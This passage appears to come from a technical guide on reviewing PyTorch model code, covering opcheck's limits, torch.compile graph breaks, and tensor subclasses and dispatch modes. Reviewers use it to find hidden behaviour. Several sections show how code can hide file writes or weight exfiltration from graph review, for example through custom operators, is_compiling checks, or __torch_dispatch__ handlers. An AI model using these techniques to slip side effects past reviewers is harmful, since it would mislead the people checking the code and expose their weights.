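The linear layer above shows how weak this connection is. The body of `custom_linear` only raises `NotImplementedError`, yet the documentation's example calls the operator on FakeTensors and confirms that the result is 2 by 3. A model that uses this operator can be traced into a normal-looking graph but will fail the first time anyone runs it.

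A harmless fake kernel is therefore no evidence of what the operator does. If it contains only a matrix multiplication, a reader learns what shape the author says the result will have and that the fake kernel itself is safe to run.

Reviewers can replace the author's fake kernel with their own, because `register_fake` overrides an existing one by default. They can write it from the operator's description, often in a line or two. They should register it after importing the author's library, because otherwise the import could replace theirs. A script then copies the shape metadata from the graph that the author supplied and runs PyTorch's `FakeTensorProp`, which recalculates the shapes at every node and overwrites the old metadata. The script can then compare the new shapes with the copy. A difference means that one of the two fake kernels is wrong, but the comparison doesn't test the real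 kernel.

### What opcheck compares

PyTorch provides `torch.library.opcheck` to test whether an author has registered an operator correctly. It takes the operator and one set of sample arguments, and runs four tests:

| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `test_schema` | The declared schema with what the operator does to the sample tensors, including overwriting them or returning their memory | A write that leaves the sample's values unchanged |
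| `test_autograd_registration` | The way the author registered the gradient formula with the ways PyTorch supports | Any mistake, if no sample input requires a gradient |
| `test_faketensor` | The metadata of the real and fake results: their number, sizes, strides, data types, devices and shared memory | Wrong values, and wrong sizes where the fake kernel returned a symbol |
| `test_aot_dispatch_dynamic` | Outputs and gradients in ordinary (eager) PyTorch with those from a compiled version | A gradient formula that is wrong in both |

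The first test would find the false declaration in `mylib::total`, the operator that doubles its input without declaring the change. PyTorch's *test custom ops* has a similar case, in which an operator with the schema `(Tensor x) -> Tensor` replaces `x` with its sine and returns a copy. On the sample value π/3, `opcheck` raises an error because `x` changed although the schema doesn't mark it as mutable. The test compares values before and after the call, so it would miss the mistake on a sample value of 0, whose sine is also 0.

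For `custom_nonzero`, `test_faketensor` can confirm that the result contains 64-bit integers, but it accepts any number of rows in place of the symbol.

The documentation describes the fourth test as a comparison with `torch.compile`. In the PyTorch 2.6 source file *generate_tests.py*, the test runs only as far as AOTAutograd, so it doesn't test the code that Inductor generates. It also doesn't test whether the gradients are mathematically correct, because both sides of the comparison use the operator author's formula. PyTorch recommends `torch.autograd.gradcheck` for that.

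The same source file shows that `opcheck` can report success for tests it has skipped. If no input requires a gradient, the autograd test returns without checking anything, but the report still lists it as `SUCCESS`. If any sample tensor is a fake or meta tensor, all four tests skip their checks and are still listed as `SUCCESS`, and the operator never runs. A supplier's log with four successes is therefore weak evidence unless it also shows the sample inputs.

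PyTorch recommends calling `opcheck` several times with representative inputs, on every device the operator supports, and with `requires_grad=True` if the operator supports training. A project with an existing test suite can use `generate_opcheck_tests`, which repeats the checks on every call the suite makes to the project's operators. It reads a file, `failures_dict.json` by default, where the project can mark checks as expected failures or skip them. Reviewers should read this file too, because the suite can pass while the file lists known faults.

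### An operator that passes and is still wrong

Suppose that an author has written a correct body for `custom_linear` but takes a shortcut in the fake kernel:

```python
@torch.library.register_fake("mylib::custom_linear")
def _(x, weight, bias):
    return torch.empty_like(x)      # right only if weight is square

torch.library.opcheck(
    custom_linear,
    (torch.randn(2, 3), torch.randn(3, 3), torch.randn(3)))
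```

All four tests pass. The real and fake results are both 2 by 3 because a layer with a 3-by-3 weight has as many outputs as inputs. If a model then uses the operator with a 5-by-3 weight and a bias of length 5, the real kernel returns a 2-by-5 tensor, but the fake kernel still returns a 2-by-3 one.

What happens next depends on how the model runs:

- In ordinary PyTorch the result is correct, because the fake kernel never runs.

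- If the next line of the model adds a vector of length 5, tracing fails, because the tracer thinks it is adding five elements to rows of three. The error points to the addition, although the mistake is in the fake kernel.

- If the next line is a ReLU, which works on any shape, `torch.compile` succeeds and the failure comes when the compiled code runs. Inductor normally inserts a check on the size and strides of the operator's result, which here raises an error like this:

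```
AssertionError: expected size 2==2, stride 5==3 at dim=0;
expected size 5==3, stride 1==1 at dim=1
```

The first number in each pair is the real value, and the second comes from the fake kernel. According to the rest of the message, the most likely cause is an incorrect fake kernel.

- An exported program can give a wrong answer without any error. Suppose that the model averages each row with `y.sum(dim=1) / y.shape[1]`. During export, `y.shape[1]` is 3, and the tracer writes this number into the graph as a constant. When somebody runs the program without Inductor, the real kernel returns rows of five, and the graph adds up five numbers and divides by 3. A row of five ones then has an average of about 1.67.

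A second call to `opcheck` with the 5-by-3 weight would have found the mistake. With the sizes in PyTorch's own example, 2 by 3 and 3 by 3, `opcheck` would miss it, and would also miss a fake kernel that doesn't transpose the weight. Samples in which unrelated dimensions have different lengths are better.

Adding more samples does not help against an author who wants to fool the tests, because the operator can behave differently on tensors the size of a real model's weights. The tests also check only tensors and the operator's registration. If `custom_linear` sent a copy of `weight` over the network on every call, including those made by `opcheck`, it would still pass all four tests. Authors should run `opcheck` because it is good at finding unintentional mistakes, but passing it does not prove what an operator does. `opcheck` also executes the operator's body, so reviewers should test other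 people's code on a machine without valuable weights.

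## Finding and preventing graph breaks in torch.compile

A fake kernel lets Dynamo trace past a custom operator. `torch.compile` breaks the graph at other code that Dynamo can't trace, because that code has no fake kernel. The code still runs, but it isn't part of any graph.

### What happens at a graph break

PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) has an example that would matter a great deal near valuable weights. Condensed, it reads:

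```python
@torch.compile
def f(x):
    h = x ** 2 / 2
    torch.save(h, "foo.pt")
    return h ** 3 / 6
```

Dynamo can't trace `torch.save`, so it produces two graphs, one for each line of arithmetic. Python writes `h` to disk after the first graph runs and before the second, and neither graph has a node for the write.

Dynamo can do this because the standard Python interpreter lets it replace a function's bytecode just before the function runs. As PyTorch's *Dynamo Deep-Dive* (2024) explains, it deals with a break in four steps:

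1. It ends the current graph and hands it to the back end to compile.
2. It writes new bytecode that calls the compiled graph and then restores the local variables and the interpreter's stack to the state they would have had in an ordinary run.
3. It puts the untraceable instruction into the new bytecode, and the interpreter executes it as usual.
4. It adds a call to a continuation function, which holds the rest of the original function.

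When Python first calls the continuation, Dynamo intercepts it like any other function and starts a new graph. If the continuation contains another break, the process repeats.

Common causes of graph breaks are `if` statements and loops that depend on tensor values, calls to `.item()` (which turns a one-element tensor into a Python number), printing and logging, many Python built-in functions, and calls into C code.

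### A branch on a tensor's values

Suppose that a function takes the cosine or the sine of its input, depending on the sign of the sum:

```python
@torch.compile
def f(x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return torch.cos(x)
    return torch.sin(x)
```

Dynamo traces without data, so it can't tell which branch to follow. It ends the first graph after the comparison. Ansel and You (2025), in *Dynamo Overview*, decompile the bytecode that Dynamo generates for a similar function. For this one, it would amount to:

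```python
def f(x):
    (positive,) = compiled_graph_0(x)    # x.sum() > 0
    if positive:
        return resume_cos(x)
    return resume_sin(x)
```

The `if` is ordinary Python that determines which graph runs next. If `x` is on a GPU, PyTorch must first copy the result of the comparison to the CPU, while the GPU waits.

*Graph Break in TorchDynamo* (2024) gives an example function that computes a cosine if the sum of its input is positive and a sine otherwise. The function needs three graphs, but a single call produces only two. When the sum is positive, the log lists one graph for the sum and comparison and another for the cosine. Dynamo traces the sine only when a later input has a sum of zero or less. The graphs listed in a test run therefore cover only the paths that the test inputs took. If the sine branch called `torch.save`, the call would not appear in that run's log.

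Rewriting the branch with `torch.cond` removes the break:

```python
return torch.cond(x.sum() > 0, lambda x: x.cos(), lambda x: x.sin(), (x,))
```

### Guards and recompilation

Dynamo also produces several graphs for functions that have no breaks. While tracing, it treats many of the function's inputs as constants and records a guard for each of these assumptions. In an example from PyTorch, a function multiplies a tensor by the length of a string. After a call with `"Hello"`, the compiled version is valid only if the string equals `"Hello"`. A call with `"Hi"` violates the guard, so Dynamo traces the function again.

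Integers start as constants too, but Dynamo replaces them with symbols once they change. Another of PyTorch's examples squares `x`, then multiplies the result by `n + 1` if `n` is at least zero and divides it by `n` otherwise. Four calls in a row give three graphs:

| Call | What Dynamo does | What the graph computes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `fn(x, 2)` | Traces with `n` as a constant | x² · 3 |
| `fn(x, 3)` | Traces again with `n` as a symbol | x² · (n + 1) |
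| `fn(x, -2)` | Traces the other branch | x² / n |
| `fn(x, 4)` | Reuses the second graph | |

Unlike the branch on `x.sum()`, this `if` doesn't cause a graph break, because the value of `n` is available during tracing and Dynamo can check it with a guard before the next call.

PyTorch stores each version as a cache entry, which consists of a guard-checking function and the bytecode to run if the guards pass. On every call, it looks for an entry whose guards pass. If it finds none, it compiles the function again and adds an entry. Each continuation function has its own entries.

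A compiled function is a set of graphs that Python selects and joins, and the set can grow while the process runs. A new input shape is often enough to add a graph. The Python source has to stay in the process along with the weights because Dynamo may need to trace it again. Approving the graphs from one run therefore doesn't cover new graphs produced by later inputs.

### Wrapping the untraceable code in an operator

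Many graph breaks come from calls to native kernels. In *Custom Ops Under torch.compile*, an opaque sine kernel produced two graphs when wrapped with `torch.autograd.Function` and one when wrapped with `custom_op`. Both versions gave the same gradients. The demonstration counts graphs by replacing the usual back end with a function that increments a counter each time Dynamo passes it a graph.

An `autograd.Function` made of PyTorch operators compiles as part of the surrounding graph, without a break, because Dynamo traces into its `forward` and `backward` methods. Dynamo also converts NumPy calls to PyTorch equivalents.

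The kernel does the same work whether it runs between two graphs after a graph break or behind a custom operator's node in one graph. The node helps a reviewer somewhat, because a script can reject it by name. But the code behind it is as hard to see as before, and there is no longer a graph break warning.

The same change works for code that ought to worry a reviewer:

```python
@torch.library.custom_op("mylib::scale", mutates_args=())
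def scale(h: Tensor) -> Tensor:
    torch.save(h, "foo.pt")
    return h.clone()

@scale.register_fake
def _(h):
    return torch.empty_like(h)
```

If `f` calls `scale(h)` instead of `torch.save`, Dynamo captures one graph, and the program still writes the file. PyTorch's *Use fullgraph=True to Identify and Eliminate Graph Breaks* recommends custom operators only for pure functions, which always return the same output for the same inputs and have no side effects such as writing files. PyTorch does not enforce this or guarantee correct results for other functions.

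### How many breaks a compiler can remove

Kashmira, Flautner and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMend*, measured how common graph breaks are in published models and how many an automatic tool can remove. They examined 195 models from Hugging Face: the top 100 trending, the 30 most downloaded and 65 chosen at random. They found 147 graph breaks across 27 of these models, including widely used ones such as OpenAI's Whisper-small and Google's T5-small.

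GraphMend rewrites the Python source before Dynamo sees the bytecode, since the structure of an `if` or a logging call is easier to recognise there. It changes a piece of code only if it can establish that the model's behaviour stays the same. The counts below are the sums of the paper's figures for each model:

| Cause of the break | Breaks | What GraphMend does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Branch on tensor values | 53 | Computes both branches and selects a result with `torch.where` |
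| Logging call | 52 | Saves the call and its arguments, and makes the call after the graph has run |
| Check that two tensors are equal | 5 | Replaces it with an assertion inside the graph |
| `.item()`, or an operator whose result depends on the data in shape or value | 37 | Nothing |

GraphMend removed 107 of the 147 breaks. It removed every break in 21 models, some in 3, and none in the other 3. Kashmira and colleagues attribute the 40 remaining breaks to the causes in the last row, though by their own counts three must have had another cause. They say that rewriting the source can't remove the breaks in that row, because the program needs a value or a shape that doesn't exist until it runs.

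Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct had five graph breaks, all caused by branches on tensor values. In the one the paper shows, the code calls one of two functions depending on how the largest position number in the input compares with a threshold. Two nearby `hasattr` checks cause no break because their results don't depend on tensor data. GraphMend removed all five breaks by computing both branches before choosing between them. This made the first forward pass up to 4.3 times as fast and later passes about 1.14 times as fast. GPU time was 99.64 milliseconds with both branches computed, compared with 99.60 for a version fixed by hand that computes only one.

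Across the 24 models that GraphMend improved, the first pass was about 5 times as fast on average and up to 26 times as fast. Most of this gain comes from less compilation time, because without GraphMend, PyTorch stops at each break to trace and compile the next graph. BART-large-CNN, which has seven breaks, went from 12.18 seconds to 0.58. Later passes ran 1.05 to 1.39 times as fast. The tests used PyTorch 2.12 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the models' outputs were identical before and after.

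GraphMend is designed for speed, and some of its rewrites are more useful to a reviewer than others. After the `torch.where` rewrite, the graph shows the work of both branches. The logging rewrite only delays the call, which still runs in Python. If the call prints a tensor, GraphMend keeps a copy and prints it after the graph has finished.

### Finding and removing breaks

An author who wants a single graph can proceed as follows.

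1. List the breaks. Running the program with `TORCH_LOGS=graph_breaks` prints each break and its cause, and `TORCH_LOGS=graph_code` prints the graphs. `torch._dynamo.explain(f)(x)` returns a similar report for one call. It is worth using both, since a user in the forum thread *Graph breaks or No graph breaks in torchdynamo* got different results from them on a branch like the one above. The inputs should exercise every branch.

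2. Rewrite the code at each break, using the table below.

3. Compile with `torch.compile(f, fullgraph=True)`. PyTorch then raises an error at the first break, so the author may have to repeat this several times.

The log can list one break several times. If `f` calls a function that calls another function, and the break is in the innermost one, Dynamo traces all three as separate top-level functions and hits the same break three times. A newer option, `torch._dynamo.config.nested_graph_breaks`, lets Dynamo resume tracing inside the inner function. PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026) reports that the option reduced the number of breaks by up to 67% in tests on open-source models with graph breaks. It was still off by default in May 2026. Printing the setting shows whether it is on in the installed version.

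Most of the fixes below come from PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025). The last column shows where the code ends up.

| Code at the break | Usual fix | Where it runs afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Branch on tensor values | `torch.where` or `torch.cond` | In the graph |
| `.item()` | Set `torch._dynamo.config.capture_scalar_outputs = True` | In the graph |
| Printing or logging | Delete it, or add the function to `reorderable_logging_functions` | Nowhere, or in Python after the graph |
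| Reading or writing files | Move it out of the compiled function | In Python, outside the graph |
| Call to a native kernel | Wrap it in a custom operator | Behind a node |

The `reorderable_logging_functions` setting works for some functions, but not for the methods of logger objects, which most Python programs use to write logs. As a result, it removed none of the logging breaks in the GraphMend study.

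Sometimes an author has to accept a break, for example in a library that they can't edit. Version 2.9 added a switch for this, which PyTorch labelled as unstable:

```python
@torch._dynamo.error_on_graph_break(True)
@torch.compile
def f(x):
    x = x + 1
    with torch._dynamo.error_on_graph_break(False):
        third_party_step(x)      # may break the graph
    return x + 2
```

A graph break anywhere in `f` raises an error, except inside the `with` block. The `error_on_graph_break` setting also applies to functions that `f` calls, but any of them can change it. According to PyTorch's *Toggling error_on_graph_break* (2025), `fullgraph=True` takes precedence over the setting, and the compiled code can't turn `fullgraph` off. The setting is convenient for authors, but a reviewer should insist on `fullgraph=True`, because the setting lets the code under review permit its own breaks.

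### Decorators that change what the compiler sees

PyTorch has several decorators that tell the compiler not to trace a function in the normal way. They differ in how much of the function remains visible:

| Decorator | Dynamo's graph | Graph after AOTAutograd | With `fullgraph=True` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `torch.compiler.disable` | Nothing | Nothing | Error |
| `torch.compiler.allow_in_graph` | One opaque call | The function's operators | Passes |
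| `torch.compiler.nonstrict_trace` | One opaque call | The function's operators | Passes |
| `leaf_function` | One opaque call | One opaque call | Passes |
| `torch.library.custom_op` | One opaque node | One opaque node | Passes |

`disable` turns Dynamo off for a function and, by default, for everything the function calls. Calling the function from compiled code causes a graph break, and the function runs as ordinary Python.

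With `allow_in_graph`, Dynamo writes the call into its graph without tracing the function, and AOTAutograd traces it afterwards. PyTorch's *torch.compiler.allow_in_graph* calls it a "footgun" because it skips Dynamo's safety checks, so mistakes can give wrong results without an error. `nonstrict_trace` works similarly but accepts more kinds of input, including whole modules. It treats any tensor that the function captures from outside its arguments as a constant. In the example in PyTorch's *torch.compiler.nonstrict_trace*, the model compiles with `fullgraph=True` even though the function contains an explicit graph break.

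A reviewer who meets either of these should read the graph that AOTAutograd produces, which `TORCH_LOGS=aot_graphs` prints. Even that graph doesn't show everything the function does. AOTAutograd traces the function the way non-strict export does, so if the function also opens a file, it does so during compilation, and the graph has no node for it. The debugging back end `eager` doesn't use AOTAutograd, and the original Python function runs on every call.

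`leaf_function` is meant for code with side effects, such as logging or calls to external libraries. The developer supplies a fake kernel, and the original Python code runs every time the program runs. For a reviewer, it has no advantage over a custom operator.

### Python that runs without any break

A program with no graph breaks still runs some Python on every call. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, describe what happens when PyTorch already has a compiled version that fits the inputs:

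1. Dynamo's runtime looks through the cache entries for the function and evaluates their guards.
2. The code in the matching entry rearranges the arguments into the list of inputs that the graph expects, and finds the GPU's current work queue.
3. It calls a wrapper generated by Inductor, which allocates memory and launches the GPU kernels. This wrapper is Python code by default, and Inductor can generate it in C++ instead.

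For short GPU kernels, these steps can take longer than the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues timed a small normalisation layer on an NVIDIA H800. With default settings, the compiled version ran at 0.43 times the speed of the uncompiled one. Skipping the guards raised this to 0.53, but PyTorch may then use a graph that doesn't fit the input. With the C++ wrapper, it was 0.38, because the wrapper speeds up only the third step. Their system, Trident, compiles the guards, the preparation and the wrapper into one native module. It ran the layer at 1.11 times the uncompiled speed, and ran two language models up to 1.68 times as fast as `torch.compile`. Trident still returns to Python when no compiled version fits, and it calls the same registered ATen kernels.

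Most of this Python comes from PyTorch itself, so anyone who trusts the installed copy of PyTorch can usually trust it too. One exception is that a guard on an opaque object may call the `__eq__` method that the object's author wrote. Another is that the bytecode Dynamo generates repeats some side effects of the original function. In an example from PyTorch, a function appends to a list, and the generated bytecode does the same, although the graph has no node for the append. If the function appends an intermediate tensor to a global list, any other code in the process can read that tensor later.

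### What fullgraph=True proves

With `fullgraph=True`, PyTorch either captures the function as a single graph or raises an error, so no Python runs between two pieces of the same compiled function. This applies to each compilation separately, so the function from the table of integers raises no error even though it ends up with three graphs, one per compilation.

It doesn't restrict which operators the graph contains. The operator `mylib::scale` above passes, and so do PyTorch's own operators for getting data out. PyTorch's developers added one of these, `torch._higher_order_ops.print`, to make debugging easier. It prints tensor values without breaking the graph, and PyTorch's *Dynamo* page describes a toolkit built on it that covers activations and gradients. Printing an activation would have caused a graph break in 2024, but now the print can be a node in a complete graph, and only a check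 of the operators' names will find it.

A program can also test whether PyTorch is compiling it. PyTorch recommends this as a way to skip code that would cause a break:

```python
if not torch.compiler.is_compiling():
    torch.save(h, "foo.pt")
```

Under `torch.compile`, Dynamo leaves these lines out, so the program never writes the file. The program does write it if somebody runs the same module without `torch.compile`, perhaps to investigate an error. Someone who has approved a graph should therefore run that graph on the real weights, not the Python module it came from.

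## Tensor subclasses that run Python through __torch_dispatch__

Running an approved graph instead of the original module avoids running the module's own Python, but other Python can still run at each node. PyTorch chooses the code for an operator when the operator is called, based partly on the class of the tensors. If that class is a Python subclass of `torch.Tensor` that defines a `__torch_dispatch__` method, PyTorch calls the method where it would otherwise run a CPU or GPU kernel.

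Many ordinary models depend on this. torchao, PyTorch's library for quantization (storing numbers at lower precision to save memory), keeps compressed weights in tensor subclasses. PyTorch's DTensor, which spreads one tensor over several devices, is also a tensor subclass.

### Where PyTorch calls the method

In the documentation for version 2.14, PyTorch gives the order of the dispatch keys that matter here:

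```
vmap -> Autocast -> Autograd -> ZeroTensor -> Neg/Conj
     -> Functionalize -> Python -> Backends
```

A tensor whose class defines `__torch_dispatch__` carries the `Python` key. Autograd comes earlier in the order and takes care of the gradients. The method, or handler, only has to return a result, as a CPU kernel would, and it can produce that result in any way it likes. PyTorch passes it four arguments besides the class:

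- `func` is the operator overload, such as `torch.ops.aten.mm.default`. The expressions `torch.add(a, 2)` and `a + 2` lead to the same `func`.
- `types` contains the classes among the arguments that define a handler.
- `args` contains the operator's arguments in schema order, apart from the keyword-only ones. PyTorch leaves out trailing arguments that equal their defaults.
- `kwargs` contains the keyword-only arguments, also without those that equal their defaults.

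A class can also define `__torch_function__`, which PyTorch calls before the dispatcher. That method receives the Python function the user called, such as `torch.mean`, and it works even for classes that don't derive from `torch.Tensor`. PyTorch's documentation shows logs from both methods for a short program that creates a random tensor, doubles it, sums the result and calls `backward()`. The `__torch_function__` log has four entries, one for each of these calls. The `__torch_dispatch__` log has eight, because it lists the five operators that autograd runs for the gradient instead of `backward()`.

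Some operators never reach a handler under their own name. `aten::linear` is one of them, because PyTorch splits it up at the Autograd level.

### A weight stored as 8-bit integers

PyTorch's *Writing Your Own Quantized Tensor* (2026) builds a subclass that stores a weight matrix as 8-bit integers and one scale per row. A shorter version is:

```python
aten = torch.ops.aten

class Int8Weight(torch.Tensor):
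    @staticmethod
    @torch._dynamo.disable
    def __new__(cls, ints, scale):
        return torch.Tensor._make_wrapper_subclass(
            cls, ints.shape, strides=ints.stride(),
            dtype=scale.dtype, device=ints.device)

    @torch._dynamo.disable
    def __init__(self, ints, scale):
        self.ints, self.scale = ints, scale

    def __tensor_flatten__(self):
        return ["ints", "scale"], None

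    @classmethod
    def __tensor_unflatten__(cls, inner, meta,
                             outer_size=None, outer_stride=None):
        return cls(inner["ints"], inner["scale"])

    @classmethod
    def __torch_dispatch__(cls, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
        if func in (aten.t.default, aten.detach.default):
            w = args[0]
            out = cls(func(w.ints), func(w.scale))
            return return_and_correct_aliasing(func, args, kwargs or {}, out)
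        if func is aten.mm.default:
            x, w = args
            return torch.mm(x, w.ints.to(x.dtype)) * w.scale
        raise NotImplementedError(str(func))
```

The outer object is a wrapper. It reports a shape, a device and a 32-bit data type, but the numbers are in the two inner tensors. Suppose that the integers are `[[100, -50], [20, 40]]` and the scales are 0.01 and 0.1. The object then stands for the matrix `[[1, -0.5], [2, 4]]`. In ordinary (eager) PyTorch, a call to `torch.nn.functional.linear(x, w)` with `x = [[3, 2]]` goes like this:

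1. PyTorch breaks `aten::linear` into `aten::t`, which transposes the weight, and `aten::mm`, which multiplies two matrices.
2. The call to `aten::t` reaches the `Python` key. The handler transposes both inner tensors and wraps them in a new `Int8Weight`.
3. The call to `aten::mm` has one ordinary argument, `x`, and one `Int8Weight`, which is enough for PyTorch to call the handler again.
4. The handler converts the integers to floating point and multiplies, which gives `[[200, 140]]`. Multiplying by the scales gives `[[2, 14]]`.

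The operators inside the handler work on plain tensors, so they run ordinary kernels. The result is also a plain tensor, so later operators on it don't involve the subclass. A handler can instead wrap every result in the subclass, and PyTorch then calls the handler for every later operator that uses one of those results.

In a real model `x` would be an activation. The handler could write it to a file and still return the right product.

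### What torch.compile does with the subclass

Most of the handler's work becomes visible under `torch.compile`. Dynamo passes on a graph in which the weight is a single input of class `Int8Weight`. AOTAutograd then removes the wrapper:

1. It calls `__tensor_flatten__`, which returns the names of the inner tensors, and makes those tensors the graph's inputs. If an inner tensor is itself a subclass, it repeats the step.
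2. It calls `__tensor_unflatten__` to rebuild the wrapper around fake inner tensors, and runs the program on the result. PyTorch calls the handler during this run, and AOTAutograd records the operators that the handler calls.
3. It flattens any results that are subclasses, so that the graph returns only plain tensors.

For the linear layer, the graph is roughly this:

```
ints_t  = aten.t.default(ints)
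scale_t = aten.t.default(scale)
w       = aten._to_copy.default(ints_t, dtype=torch.float32)
y       = aten.mm.default(x, w)
out     = aten.mul.Tensor(y, scale_t)
```

A reviewer can compare these five operators with an allowlist. The compiled code does the arithmetic without calling the handler.

Some of the class's Python still runs on every call. In source code from May 2026, PyTorch unwraps each subclass input by calling `__tensor_flatten__` again and reading the attributes it names. If a result has to be a subclass, PyTorch rebuilds it with `__tensor_unflatten__`, which normally runs the constructor. The example returns a plain tensor, so it needs only the unwrapping. The class's author writes these methods and can also define the attributes as Python properties, so even reading an attribute can run the author's code.

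PyTorch's test for a traceable subclass looks only for the two flattening methods. PyTorch notes in the source that passing this test isn't enough, because the handler must also consist of operations that the tracer can record. What happens otherwise depends on the handler:

| In the handler | What happens during tracing | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATen operators | AOTAutograd records them | They run from the graph |
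| A custom operator | AOTAutograd records one opaque node | The operator's body runs on every call |
| Writing to a file | The write happens, and the graph has no node for it | The compiled code never writes |
| Conversion to NumPy, or an `if` on tensor values | An error, because fake tensors have no data | |

The third row can mislead someone comparing an eager run with a compiled one, because the same handler writes a file on every call in the eager run but only at compile time in the compiled run.

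### What torch.export does with the subclass

An exported program has to work in C++, where there is no Python to unwrap a tensor on each call. PyTorch therefore unwraps subclass parameters ahead of time, in `run_decompositions`, according to a comment in its *Source code for torch.export.exported_program* for version 2.7. This step replaces the weight in the program's state with its integers and scales, and retraces the graph. With the default decomposition table, the retraced graph should have the same five operations as above, except that `aten::permute` replaces `aten::t`.

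Before that step, the program that `torch.export.export` returns can still hold subclass weights. Its graph would have a single `aten::linear` node with an input for the weight, just as it would for an ordinary matrix. The source code from May 2026 in which PyTorch turns a program into a runnable module with `ep.module()` copies the stored parameters and constants into the module as they are. Anyone who calls that module then runs the handler in eager mode, at every operator that receives the weight. On version 2.15 or any other, this line lists the classes that a program holds:

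```python
{name: type(t) for name, t in ep.state_dict.items()}
```

Unwrapping can fail or leave something out:

- With an empty decomposition table, PyTorch tries to keep `aten::linear` whole. `Int8Weight` has no rule for that operator, so the retrace would probably stop with an error. An author can add one.
- In the 2.7 source, PyTorch skips the unwrapping if the program contains a gradient graph as well as a forward graph.
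- The comment covers parameters. A subclass can also be among the program's constants, or arrive later as an input.

`run_decompositions` executes the handler and the constructor when it retraces, so it should run on the same isolated machine as the export. Whoever holds the real weights then has to produce the integers and scales, using quantization code they have reviewed.

### Dispatch modes

A subclass handler runs only when one of its tensors is among the arguments. Inside a `with` block that activates a `TorchDispatchMode`, PyTorch passes operator calls to the mode's handler whatever the class of their arguments. *TorchDispatchMode for Debugging, Testing, and More* points out that this includes functions such as `torch.randn`, which take no tensors. If several modes are active, the innermost runs first, and all of them run before any subclass handler. PyTorch disables a mode while its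 handler is running, to avoid an endless loop.

People use modes to log operators, count arithmetic operations or track memory. PyTorch's own tracers are built on them too.

By default, an active mode usually makes `torch.compile` fall back to eager PyTorch so that the mode receives every operator. A `with` statement elsewhere may therefore cause a program tested in compiled form to run uncompiled, with a Python call at each operator. A mode can opt out through a method named `ignore_compile_internals`. PyTorch then runs the compiled code as usual, so a logging mode around a compiled `x.sin().cos()` records neither operator.

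The function `register_torch_dispatch` adds a rule for one operator in combination with one mode or subclass. In the documentation for version 2.13, PyTorch has an example that amounts to this:

```python
@torch.library.custom_op("mylib::foo", mutates_args=())
def foo(x: Tensor) -> Tensor:
    return x.clone()

class MyMode(TorchDispatchMode):
    def __torch_dispatch__(self, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
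        return func(*args, **(kwargs or {}))

@torch.library.register_torch_dispatch("mylib::foo", MyMode)
def _(mode, func, types, args, kwargs):
    return args[0] + 1
```

If `x` is 3, `foo(x)` returns 3, but inside `with MyMode():` it returns 4. The operator's body only copies its input, and the mode's handler only passes calls on, so a reviewer who reads both won't find the addition. The rule that adds 1 can be in a third file, written by a different author.

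### An approved graph that still runs Python

The exported graph of the small model from the beginning contains only `aten::linear` and `aten::relu`, which any allowlist would permit. Suppose that someone runs it like this:

```python
seen = []

class Record(TorchDispatchMode):
    def __torch_dispatch__(self, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
        seen.append((func, args))
        return func(*args, **(kwargs or {}))

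x = torch.randn(2, 4)
program = torch.export.export(Small(), (x,)).module()
with Record():
    program(x)
```

The output is correct, and `seen` contains the calls to `aten::t`, `aten::addmm` and `aten::relu` with their arguments, including the weight matrix and the bias. A malicious handler could send these arguments elsewhere or change the results.

The graph is the same with or without the mode, because the mode belongs to the process. Any library the process imports could activate a mode on import and never deactivate it.

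A subclass input has a similar effect without a mode. In the May 2026 source, before `ep.module()` runs the graph, PyTorch checks that the inputs use the same containers as those used for the export (the same tuples, lists and dictionary keys) and evaluates guards on properties such as shape. Neither check requires an input to be a plain `torch.Tensor`. If the subclass's `__torch_dispatch__` handler wraps each result in the subclass again, it runs at every node that depends on that input.

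### Checking types and modes

The holders of the weights can test for both just before they run a program:

```python
from torch.utils._python_dispatch import _get_current_dispatch_mode_stack
from torch._ops import _len_torch_dispatch_stack_pre_dispatch

def run_checked(ep, *inputs):
    held = [*ep.state_dict.values(), *ep.constants.values(), *inputs]
    for t in held:
        if type(t) is not torch.Tensor and type(t) is not torch.nn.Parameter:
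            raise TypeError("not a plain tensor")
    if (_get_current_dispatch_mode_stack()
            or _len_torch_dispatch_stack_pre_dispatch()):
        raise RuntimeError("a dispatch mode is active")
    return ep.module()(*inputs)
```

The function accepts only tensors as inputs, passed one by one. A program that takes numbers or nested containers needs a longer version.

The type test has to be exact because `isinstance(t, torch.Tensor)` is true for every subclass, and `isinstance(t, torch.nn.Parameter)` is true even for an `Int8Weight` wrapped in `nn.Parameter`. The test should compare types with `is`, because a hostile class can redefine the results of `==` and `in`. An exact test also rejects custom objects among the constants and classes that define only `__torch_function__`.

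PyTorch keeps two stacks of dispatch modes, one of them for tracing above the Autograd level, and the code tests both. The functions it calls are private and may change between versions. Modes are local to a thread, so the check has to run in the thread that will run the program. Modes for `__torch_function__` have a separate stack, which `torch.overrides._get_current_function_mode_stack()` returns. A non-empty stack there can be harmless, because `torch.set_default_device` uses such a mode.

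These tests will find a forgotten debugging mode or an input of the wrong class. They are weaker against hostile code already running in the process, which could replace the checking function or the dispatcher's kernels. The process should import only reviewed packages in any case.

### Quantized and distributed models

`run_checked` would reject many legitimate models. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, shows how to quantize the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with torchao and share the result as a checkpoint. torchao's developers expect more tensor subclasses, and PyTorch's *Contributor Guide* tells contributors to define a new one when they need a data type or packing format that doesn't exist yet.

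For a quantized model, it is best to flatten the weights before the review. `run_decompositions` does this after export. An author can also do it before export with torchao's `unwrap_tensor_subclass`, which PyTorch lists among the utilities of version 0.17. The reviewer then gets a graph that shows the conversion and scaling as ordinary operators, and the strict type test passes. Flattening changes the parameter names, so whoever holds the weights needs a list that matches the old names to the new ones.

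If a model has to run with its subclasses intact, the reviewer can allow particular classes, such as `Int8Tensor` from a reviewed copy of torchao. The test should also follow `__tensor_flatten__` to check the inner tensors, because subclasses can wrap one another. PyTorch recommends nesting subclasses to combine features. For example, a DTensor can wrap a quantized tensor so that devices exchange the smaller, compressed numbers.

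DTensor is harder to do without. Each process holds only its own piece of the tensor and a record of how the pieces fit together. The handler uses that record to decide when the processes must exchange data, and tracing through the handler puts those exchanges into the graph as collective operators. A reviewer who wants a plain-tensor graph of a distributed model therefore has to permit some of these operators and check their process groups, as for any other collective.

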